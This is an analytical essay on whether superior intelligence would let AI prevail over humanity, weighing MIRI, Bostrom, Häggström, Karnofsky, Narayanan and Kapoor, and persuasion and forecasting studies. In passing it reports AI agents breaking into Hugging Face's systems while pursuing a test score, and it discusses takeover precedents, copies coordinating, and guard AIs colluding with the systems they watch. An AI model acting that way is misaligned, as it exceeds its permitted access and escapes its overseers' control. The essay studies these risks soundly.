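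However, the calculation compares the speed of transistors and neurons, not the speed of thought. A machine may need an enormous number of operations for each step of reasoning. Transistors were already a million times faster than neurons in 2014, and today's models run on chips made of them, yet METR finds that agents typically finish its tasks only several times faster than people. A millionfold speed-up might still be possible, but it doesn't follow from the speed of the parts alone.

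Second, MIRI treats years of thought as years of progress. But a century of human science also includes growing crops, building instruments and waiting for results. MIRI concedes in a footnote that if a discovery needed a huge particle accelerator, building it could matter more than thinking speed, and that delays from experiments may be common. It also compares the fast AI to someone who travels a thousand years into the past and comes to dominate that era, but this traveller can bring any modern technology he likes. Without it, he would know how an engine works but still have to find people willing to mine the ore.

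### Is the claim true by definition?

The reply to the second charge is odder than the others. MIRI says the assumption that more intelligence brings matching power is either too strong for Bostrom to have made, "or it's trivial" if "intelligence" means a particular kind of power. It then more or less adopts that meaning, calling "intelligence" as good a name as any for the kind of power that doesn't depend on physical strength or the details of an agent's surroundings.

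Under that definition, a more intelligent machine is necessarily more powerful in this respect. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence in terms of two skills, prediction and steering. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they write that two minds extremely good at steering through the world will often steer to different places. If being good at steering means getting the world to where you want it, intelligence again includes power by definition.

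There is nothing wrong with defining intelligence as the power to shape the future, but this definition makes it harder to show that an AI is intelligent. High marks in mathematics and a long time horizon become only indirect evidence. Similarly, if we called people strong only when they won fights, strong people would win fights by definition, but we could no longer tell that someone was strong by watching him lift weights. Forecasters make a mistake if they show that AI is becoming intelligent in the sense that tests measure and then conclude that it will be powerful because intelligence means power by definition.

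MIRI's definition covers only part of what an AI would need to prevail over humanity. MIRI deliberately leaves out the AI's circumstances, such as who owns the factories and whether anyone has noticed its plan, and these can decide who wins. An AI with Bostrom's superpowers would outdo civilisation by definition, so his case depends on whether any AI will ever have them.

### Two senses of intelligence

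Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a different ambiguity in the word. They set out the standard argument for existential risk (the risk of human extinction) like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

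The second premise is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", the claim that a highly intelligent machine could have any goal, even one as narrow as making paperclips. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. The first is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

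They then try to use one meaning throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks false, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a superintelligence should be better at this. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, plays chess and Go far better than any human but threatens nobody, because its reasoning is limited to the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. But they argue that a machine that could do this could also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think it arbitrary to assume that it could have only the first of these thoughts.

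The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. On the first premise, he accepts that a superintelligence must be able to reason about ethics, since it exceeds people in every field that matters. But he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he counts ethical reasoning as instrumental too.

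On the second premise, he considers four ways a superintelligence might keep a terrible goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, but this contradicts the definition of superintelligence. It might be able to reflect on them but not do so, which he thinks may depend on its design. It might revise its goals and not act on the new ones, but that makes no sense if an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve.

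Häggström's case rests on the remaining possibility, that the AI reflects and decides to change nothing. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can judge another goal only by how many paperclips would result from adopting it. Switching to nature conservation would normally mean fewer paperclips, so the AI doesn't switch. Häggström allows for exceptions. If a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the first AI took up conservation, and promised 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did, the first AI would change its goal because that would mean more paperclips.

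He also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could ask whether killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the answer may be no. If it means "causes more suffering", the AI can agree and carry on, because it doesn't care about suffering.

Häggström admits one serious gap in his case for stable goals. It partly assumes that there are no objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and then feel compelled to follow. He doubts that such truths exist, and concludes that the possibility lowers the risk without removing it.

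Häggström has the better argument about goals. A good poker player understands generosity and still takes everyone's money. Müller and Cannon show that a superintelligence could think about ethics, but their argument also requires that this thinking would motivate it.

The two sides barely dispute the claim about power, because both accept the phrase "out of human control" in the first premise. Müller and Cannon offer little support for it beyond saying that it is hard to control entities more intelligent than we are. Häggström traces the idea to Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage. Häggström himself argues that the paperclip AI would succeed because "achieving goals is exactly what instrumental intelligence is defined to be good at". This is again the argument from definition, which can guarantee that such an AI is good at reaching its goals, but not that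 any AI will be good enough to defeat everyone who objects.

### Argued, assumed or never claimed

| Text | Strongest claim about power | Main grounds | Argued or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's earlier paper | Quite possibly, almost any possible outcome | Better planning and new technologies | Mostly assumed |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) | AI could prevail over humanity | Human dominance, advantages of machines, self-improvement | Argued, if rapid self-improvement happens |
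| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | AI would prevail over humanity | Physical limits far above the brain, comparisons with animals and history | Argued, but for less certainty than the title expresses |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | AI prevails in one of two endings | Forecasts of AI research, then a story | Argued up to superintelligence, mostly told as a story after that |
| Müller and Cannon's first premise | AI would be out of human control | More intelligent entities are hard to control | Assumed |

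*The Power of Intelligence* observes that people often implicitly assume that a superintelligence's power would be "practically unbounded". This describes Bostrom's earlier paper fairly well, but not the two books or *AI 2027*, none of which depends on a superintelligence having unlimited power.

Other writers on AGI don't make this kind of claim. Chen and colleagues believe that AGI already exists but don't conclude that it can overpower anyone. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its performance at paid work. A system could do that work very well while its owners, customers and regulators remained in charge.

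The two books and *AI 2027* offer arguments for AI's extreme power rather than merely assuming it. They give detailed reasons why machines could think faster than people and improve quickly, but much less support for the claim that this would be enough to beat opponents who own nearly everything at the start and may have capable AI of their own.

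## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power: evolution, history and contests

Forecasters who expect AI to prevail over humanity rely heavily on comparisons. They say that people came to dominate chimpanzees, that a few hundred Spaniards overthrew two empires, and that a large enough population can usually overwhelm a small one. Even if the facts are right, each comparison supports a different conclusion about AI.

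### Humans and chimpanzees

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. Yet there are eight billion people, while chimpanzees survive only where people let them. If the difference in brains explains this, then a modest difference can lead to a decisive advantage. The comparison doesn't show how large a difference is needed, and Davis's comparison of elephants with mice suggests that many differences have no such effect.

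The main objection is that humans became powerful long after their brains reached their present size. People with brains like ours have existed for at least 200,000 years, but for most of that time they were few in number and lived by foraging. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago. In the meantime, people had accumulated knowledge without any growth in their brains. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The explorers were no less intelligent, but nobody had taught them how to find and prepare the food.

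In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from a demonstration. So our ancestors' main advantage may have been a talent for copying, and most of their power came later, once they had more knowledge worth copying.

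This argument is a good reply to the view that intelligence brings power on its own, but it is less reassuring about AI. Chimpanzees had just as much time as humans and accumulated very little, so a difference in brains was still necessary. A language model also starts with much of what people have written down, and a developer can copy everything it has learned exactly to another machine, while every child has to learn from the beginning.

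But a model doesn't inherit the factories, the laws or the skills that nobody has written down. Current systems also learn poorly from experience after training, which matters because a culture needs to make new discoveries as well as copy old ones. Chimpanzees, for their part, did not anticipate the rise of humans and had no allies as intelligent as humans.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote five years before *AI 2027*, compares an AI takeover to three conquests in human history. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Between 1507 and 1515, Afonso de Albuquerque seized Hormuz, Goa and Malacca with small fleets and gave Portugal a hold on much of the Indian Ocean's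 trade.

These men commanded a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and quarrelled with their own side. They had better weapons than their opponents, but no machine guns. Kokotajlo infers that an AI with a moderate lead in technology and cunning might also conquer a great deal from a small base. If the argument is sound, an AI could take over without being vastly superior to people.

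Historians object that the Spaniards did not win alone. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. He came back the next year with tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs, who did most of the fighting. By then smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population, including an emperor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and his sons had just fought a civil war over the throne.

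Kokotajlo answers both points. He includes Albuquerque because disease gave the Portuguese no such help in Asia. He counts the alliances as part of the method, since an AI could also recruit people and turn its enemies against each other. That is plausible, but the lesson is then that a small newcomer can tip the balance among divided opponents, not that it can beat them when they are united. Albuquerque is also a weaker example of conquest than the other two, because he took ports and left the interior of India alone. He also failed to take Aden.

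The three cases are also all successes, so they show that such conquests are possible but not how often attempts succeed. In a failed attempt in 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived.

Also, nobody has shown that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs. The Spaniards had steel, horses, ships and experience of earlier conquests in the Caribbean. Their victories are therefore evidence of the power of technology and experience, and an AI would still have to acquire comparable advantages.

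### Many copies of an ordinary mind

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) doesn't need superintelligence at all. It relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Suppose that training a human-level system takes $10^{30}$ operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ per second. A year has about $3.2 \times 10^7$ seconds, so the computers that trained the system could do this instead:

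$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.2 \times 10^{7}} \approx 3 \times 10^{8}$$

That is about 300 million copies working for a year. These round numbers are illustrative, but Karnofsky also estimates several hundred million. He argues that a population of that size, with ordinary human skills and a shared aim, could earn money, break into computers, recruit human helpers and become impossible to dislodge.

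If he is right, it doesn't matter much whether intelligence has a ceiling just above the human level. But his argument holds only if the copies want roughly the same thing, coordinate without anyone stopping them, and keep control of computers that belong to somebody else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 divided up work without orders, but there were only about 700 of them, and they ran on OpenAI's machines.

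A head count may also exaggerate what the copies could do. People make different mistakes, so one can often catch another's error, while copies of one model may all miss the same errors. Extra copies also help little when each step of a job depends on the one before.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that comparing species by intelligence is a mistake. They argue that power matters instead, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people hardly differ biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate. Our tools and knowledge have already made us "superintelligent", by the standard of power, compared with people who had no technology.

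Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI should be compared with people who use AI. They grant that people are slow, which is why a chess player working with a computer can hardly do better than accept its moves. But they think few real-world tasks depend on speed. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow tool and people run the rest.

They also accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They hope to keep capability from turning into power, because institutions can decide what a system has access to. A company can give an AI agent only the permissions its job requires, audit it, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. Adoption is also slow. Factories took nearly forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign them around it. Hospitals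 have become careful after failures like that of a widely used AI tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

The comparison with people who use AI works only while the AI remains a tool. If a system acts against its owners, they can't count its abilities as theirs. They might have other AI systems to use against it, but then the outcome depends on which systems are better and whether the owners keep control of theirs.

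The chess example is also awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. In a field where people add nothing to the machine's decisions, requiring their approval only slows it down, and a competitor who drops the requirement gains an advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such races as an old problem that regulation can solve industry by industry, as it did with unsafe food and steamboats. But they leave out military AI, and armed forces have the strongest reasons to race and no regulator above them.

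### The reply from the AI Futures Project

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes six of their claims. The first is that adoption is slow. The paper argues that the boldest users set the pace, rather than the most cautious ones. One study found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and most had not waited for a hospital committee. In *AI 2027*, the organisation's scenario, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The argument is strong for AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as it works. The doctors are a weaker example, because asking ChatGPT for a second opinion gives it very little power.

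Another dispute is over what limits the speed of AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they could gather experience only as fast as safety allowed. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the real obstacle is how much data today's systems need, which could fall. Teenagers have already had sixteen years of practice at moving around in the world, but that shows only that a system needs the right preparation. The reply is less convincing for drug trials, because patients take just as long to recover however clever the researcher is.

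Narayanan and Kapoor also think the usual conception of superintelligence is incoherent. The AI Futures Project responds by citing a partly joking 2017 paper that uses the same kind of argument to prove that no machine could be larger than a person. "Larger" is also vague, since it could mean height, weight or volume, but a jumbo jet is larger than a person in any useful sense. The organisation says that Mozart was likewise more intelligent than a tree shrew. This reply works if AI surpasses people at nearly everything, but not if a system is far better at some things and worse at others.

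The two sides agree that audits and restricted permissions are useful for controlling early systems. The AI Futures Project doubts that these measures would hold against a much more capable opponent, just as a good password stops an ordinary thief but not a national intelligence agency. If the AI systems acting as guards were also hostile, they might make a deal with the ones they were guarding.

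The last two disputes are about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because its true probability might be zero. The AI Futures Project admits that the risk from AI is harder to estimate than the risk of nuclear war, but calls this a difference of degree because forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. It adds that many people dismissed a pandemic as speculative in early 2020. It also argues against leaving distant dangers for later, citing antibiotic resistance as a problem that earlier action would have eased. These arguments support caution if intelligence might bring power, but they are not evidence that it does.

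The sides are closer than this list suggests. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) is a joint statement in which both sides agree that AI works mostly like a normal tool until someone builds a strong form of AGI. They disagree about whether that will happen soon and what would follow.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also note in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that slow adoption offers limited protection against misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Safety from misuse therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared. The July incident fits this worry, because OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without Hugging Face ever deciding to give them access.

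### A prediction that can fail

Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many fields, including forecasting and persuasion, human performance is already close to a limit set by chance. They make a testable prediction that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" trained people at predicting elections and other geopolitical events, least of all when those people work in teams and have simple software to help them. They predict the same for talking people into doing things that are against their own interests. They admit that it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience.

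The AI Futures Project replies that there is no natural "human level". The best forecasters of 1980 were professional pundits, and researchers later found people who beat them. There was no reason for evolution to make our ancestors as good at forecasting as possible. But the Project concedes in a footnote that the limit could be "exactly where we are now".

### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) covers 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader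 was a person or an AI.

The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also had good reason to try hard, since they chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
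| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The changes are relative to a chat about a non-political topic. In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been luck.

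The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and pace, and it then did as well as the coached debaters. It normally wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Without the limits, it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

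These results don't meet the conditions of the prediction. The debaters and canvassers were trained, but they worked alone, and the software stopped them from pasting prepared text, so they lacked even a simple tool. More importantly, participants only agreed with a policy in a survey, and nobody acted against their own interest.

The fourth experiment did involve real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion remains untested, because they had already rejected a similar test with a £20 bonus on the grounds that people often give to charity of their own accord.

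The reasoning behind it looks weaker, though. They chose persuasion as a field where people are already near the limit, but even champions shifted political attitudes much less than AI did. The AI's advantage also came from speed, which they consider irrelevant to most tasks. Speed matters to a campaign that has to talk to a million voters, even if slow typing could be called a minor human weakness.

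Power also depends on how large the effect is and how long it lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers, and most voters won't spend a quarter of an hour with a persuasive chatbot. Any power gained this way might go mainly to whoever controls the best systems, because they can decide what the systems argue for.

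### Forecasting

AI has improved at forecasting faster than forecasters expected. The website Metaculus holds a seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, open to people and AI systems. In July 2026 Metaculus users gave a 15 per cent chance that an AI would win the summer cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*. An AI won the cup on 5 September. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The developer of the winning system had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

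The systems combine ordinary language models with software that guides their research. Their main advantage is again speed. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one tournament question. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take the forecaster a week.

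The cup fits the prediction only in part. Some questions were about politics, such as whether an American state or an EU country would restrict data centres, but others were about oil prices or a virus outbreak. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and they competed as individuals. All the questions resolved within four months. Luck also matters in a single tournament, and people had taken the top two places in the spring.

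The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI models with superforecasters. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A forecast of 70 per cent for an event that happens scores $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, and the researchers projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, they thought AI had probably caught up, as they reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

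Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024, so improving machines are being compared with an old result. The company's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* adds that its method depends on combining the views of many trained people, and that no AI developer has accepted its invitation to a proper contest. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the prediction is explicitly about teams. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compares ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they were given along with some questions, which also combine many people's views. After allowing for chance, none of the 527 forecasters had beaten those prices, and neither had the superforecasters.

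Matching people's performance doesn't refute the claim that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" them, so this half of the prediction could still be right, though AI is much closer to disproving it than it was in 2025. A fair test would give the same few hundred new political questions to the best AI systems and to a team of superforecasters with ordinary software. The team couldn't use the AI systems' forecasts, because it could copy them and never fall far behind. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja predicts with 60 per cent confidence that AI will outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. Both predictions could come true, because the people in Khoja's have no AI assistance and needn't work in teams.

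Even a clear win would not show how much power it brings. One of Preseen's developers used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. When Astral Codex Ten asked whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, he said no. The easy money on Kalshi is limited, his AI had already taken most of it, and other people with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest.

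## What no intelligence could do: limits from physics, chaos and computation

No machine could send a message faster than light, forecast the weather for a particular day next year, or determine for every program whether it will ever stop. Even a superintelligence therefore couldn't do everything. People face the same limits, so whether a superintelligence could prevail over them depends on how far above human ability those limits lie, and on whether the limits affect the skills that decide conflicts.

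### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. The standard example is the weather. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) notes that after about ten days, the best simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

Heninger works through a simpler example, a game of pinball, for AI Impacts. Three disks, each with a radius $R$ of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with a gap $L$ of 5 cm between any two. A ball bounces between them without friction, and the player wants to keep it there as long as possible. The ball leaves each disk at the same angle it arrived, so predicting its path takes only school geometry.

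Suppose the player's aim is off to one side by a tiny distance $d_0$. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets its surface at a slightly different angle, off by at least $d_0/R$. The bounce doubles this, so the ball's new direction is off by at least $2d_0/R$. It then travels at least a distance $L$ to the next disk, where it arrives off target by

$$d_1 \geq \frac{2L}{R}\,d_0 = 5\,d_0$$

Every further bounce multiplies the error by at least five. If the first error is the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ m, then after twelve bounces it is at least $5^{12} \times 10^{-10}$ m, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the middle of the disk could miss it completely.

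No predictor, however intelligent, can get past this limit without more information about where the ball started. Better measurement helps very little, because five times the precision lets the player predict only one more bounce. To predict 24 bounces, the player would have to know the starting position to within an error thousands of times smaller than a proton.

AI Impacts adds that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a law of quantum mechanics, rules out placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle alone would allow about 22 bounces to be predicted, although heat and air would probably ruin the prediction sooner. The conclusion still holds, because errors grow exponentially, and even the smallest achievable error soon becomes too large.

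AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that chaos rules out one type of story about superintelligence. In an example, an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with somebody building tiny factories that kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because at some point the outcome would depend on a chaotic system. AI Impacts admits that few people's worries depend on stories like this.

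Parts of the brain can also behave chaotically, and errors in predicting their activity grow large in less than a second. AI Impacts infers that people may be harder to manipulate than some forecasters think, since an AI couldn't simulate a person to test which sentence works. But a persuader only needs to know what tends to convince people, just as a casino makes money by knowing the averages without predicting any single spin. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI needed only this kind of knowledge to change political attitudes more than champion debaters did.

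### Controlling what nobody can predict

Good pinball players score far more than beginners, although neither can predict a dozen bounces. According to an AI Impacts piece, professionals catch the ball with the flippers and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the board. Players can therefore score much higher than the limit on predicting bounces would suggest, which undercuts the piece's claim that nobody can perform consistently well without predicting what will happen.

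Control can often replace prediction. Nobody can tell which way an upright broom will fall, but a child can balance one on her palm by watching it and moving her hand. The faster she reacts, the less far ahead she has to predict. A machine with quick sensors and motors could control many things that it couldn't predict a minute ahead. But it would need continued access to them, which intelligence alone doesn't provide and which opponents could try to cut off.

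A planner can also choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. Someone who organises a summer party months ahead can't know whether it will rain, but she can hire a tent. Similarly, an AI trying to get money or computers would have no reason to use a scheme with a hundred delicate steps if it could break into badly protected machines.

An AI would only have to outdo its opponents, who would be no better at predicting chaos. Still, chance tends to help the weaker side. A champion beats a beginner at chess practically every time but can lose to one at backgammon because of the dice. This matters most to an attacker who couldn't recover from a failure. If a failed takeover would alert everyone, an AI might get only one good attempt, and unpredictable events would make that attempt riskier.

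### Does strategy reward intelligence?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that people could keep up with a superhuman AI where it matters most, because the future is hard to predict. They expect AI to surpass people at software, hacking and much of science. But they distinguish work that others can judge when it is finished, such as a program or a bridge design, from strategies that take years to judge, such as those of a company or a country. They argue that forecasting further ahead takes more skill at first, but that extra intelligence eventually adds little because the future becomes so uncertain that a simple rule of thumb works as well as the most sophisticated analysis.

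Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. The engineers in both are equally good, so the second firm can win only through better long-term strategy. Barak and Edelman think an AI would have little or no advantage there.

Barak and Edelman's evidence comes from tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Men who later became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. The executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent.

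The data don't support that conclusion well. If running a company also takes charm, stamina and luck, the people who get the job will have lower average test scores than doctors, even if a higher score would make each of them better at it. In the same table, the heads of the smallest firms scored only 0.4 above average, less than half the margin for heads of large firms. That suggests intelligence helps, or at least helps people reach the top of large firms. We can also learn little from differences among Swedish men about a machine far outside the human range.

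Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the argument from chaos in the discussion of *AI will change the world but won't take it over*. She argues that the weather keeps returning to the same limited range of states, so knowing today's weather eventually stops helping a forecaster. Wealth and technology, by contrast, have kept growing for centuries and are still far from any physical limit. A planner that can't foresee events fifty years ahead can still accumulate resources in the meantime.

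Barak replied that the predictable part of such a trend is simple, and that the complicated part is noise in the long run. A human executive can understand the rule "keep growing", but an AI might follow it better. A firm that starts at the same size as a rival and gains 3 per cent on it each year is more than four times the rival's size after fifty years. It can do this through thousands of slightly better short-term decisions, without any deep strategy.

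Barak and Edelman could answer that the human executive can use AI for those decisions too. The result then depends on whether the AI does what the executive wants. Short-term goals don't guarantee that a tool is safe to rely on, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing only a test score. AI Impacts also doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. It accepts that unpredictability makes the difference in skill smaller than one might expect, but sees no reason to think it is close to zero. Current systems can't settle the matter, because METR measures their time horizons in hours, while strategies run for years.

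### When each extra item doubles the work

Some problems are hard even when all the facts are known. Suppose two heirs want to divide a houseful of objects with known prices so that each gets exactly half the value. The obvious method is to try every division. Each object can go to either heir, so every added object doubles the number of divisions. A computer that checks a billion divisions per second needs about one second for 30 objects, 37 years for 60 and 40 trillion years for 100. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more objects in the same time.

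A cleverer method helps much more than a faster machine. The computer can split 100 objects into two groups of 50, list every total that one heir could get from each group, and look for two totals, one from each list, that add up to exactly half the value. This takes roughly $2^{50}$ steps, or about two weeks, if the computer has an enormous memory. But the work still doubles with every two objects added. Most computer scientists believe that no method stays fast on every problem of this kind as the problems get larger, but nobody has proved it, so this limit is less certain than the one on pinball.

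In practice the heirs probably don't need an exact answer. They could go through the objects from the most expensive to the cheapest and give each one to whoever has received less value so far. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second. The final difference in value can't be more than the price of the most expensive object, and it is usually far less. Many hard planning problems, such as routing lorries or scheduling factories, also have good enough answers that are easy to find.

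Codebreaking is an exception, because an encryption key that is almost right is useless. Each bit added to a key doubles the number of keys to try, so good encryption could resist even a very intelligent attacker that found no shortcut. The attacker might still steal the password or find a mistake in the software. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI tools could write much more software with a mathematical proof that it is secure. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so a person or a simple program could verify the work of a much more capable system. If such software became common, the limits of computation would protect defenders in practice.

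### What faster thinking cannot speed up

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considers what millions of copies of an AI would achieve if each were smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and worked 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that they would transform the world within days and the idea that they would make little difference. Borrowing from economics, he asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a project would achieve if the people or machines working on it were smarter.

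He lists five things that limit these returns. The outside world has its own speed; for example, cells take days to grow however fast anyone thinks. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where ingenious theorists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People also impose constraints through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Finally, no intelligence can break physical laws.

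A hypothetical drug project shows how the speed of physical processes limits progress. The project needs five rounds of work, each dependent on the one before. In each round, the researchers spend six months on analysis and design, then wait six months for the results of an animal experiment.

| Who does the thinking | Rounds | Thinking per round | Experiment per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
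| People | 5 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| AI, 100 times as fast | 5 | about 2 days | 6 months | about 30 months |
| AI, infinitely fast | 5 | none | 6 months | 30 months |
| AI, 100 times as fast and better at choosing experiments | 2 | about 2 days | 6 months | about 12 months |

Thinking a hundred times faster makes the project only twice as fast, and thinking even faster barely helps. Better judgement helps more because it reduces the number of experiments needed. An AI could also test many drugs at once in each round, or find a way to replace the animals with cells that respond in days.

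Amodei also thinks that other factors limit intelligence in the short run, but that it finds ways around most of them in the long run. His example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists knew about for 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. The delay was due more to a missing idea than to a lack of experiments. He says his guess is that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but he is very sceptical that it could do a century's work in one. He has worked as a biologist, but he also runs a company that sells AI.

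Some readers thought Amodei's numbers were too low. In the comments on his essay, one objected that he gives no reason for AI to stop slightly above the best humans. Another asked how anyone could be confident that there is no way around the bottlenecks, when AI could put more thought into a subject than our whole civilisation has so far. These are fair criticisms of his numbers, but they don't remove the delays, because somebody would still have to find, build and test a way around a six-month experiment.

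The list also changes if the AI is hostile. Amodei assumes an AI that wouldn't want to break laws or hurt people, and leaves any other kind to the discussion of risks. A hostile AI could skip the clinical trials, but people could still resist it by refusing to sell it chemicals, switching off its computers or fighting it. Slow experiments would also give its opponents time to notice what it was doing.

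### How far computers could go beyond the brain

Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, enough for about $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures per second at that limit. If each arithmetic operation erases 16 bits, a perfectly efficient computer using the same power could do about $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations per second.

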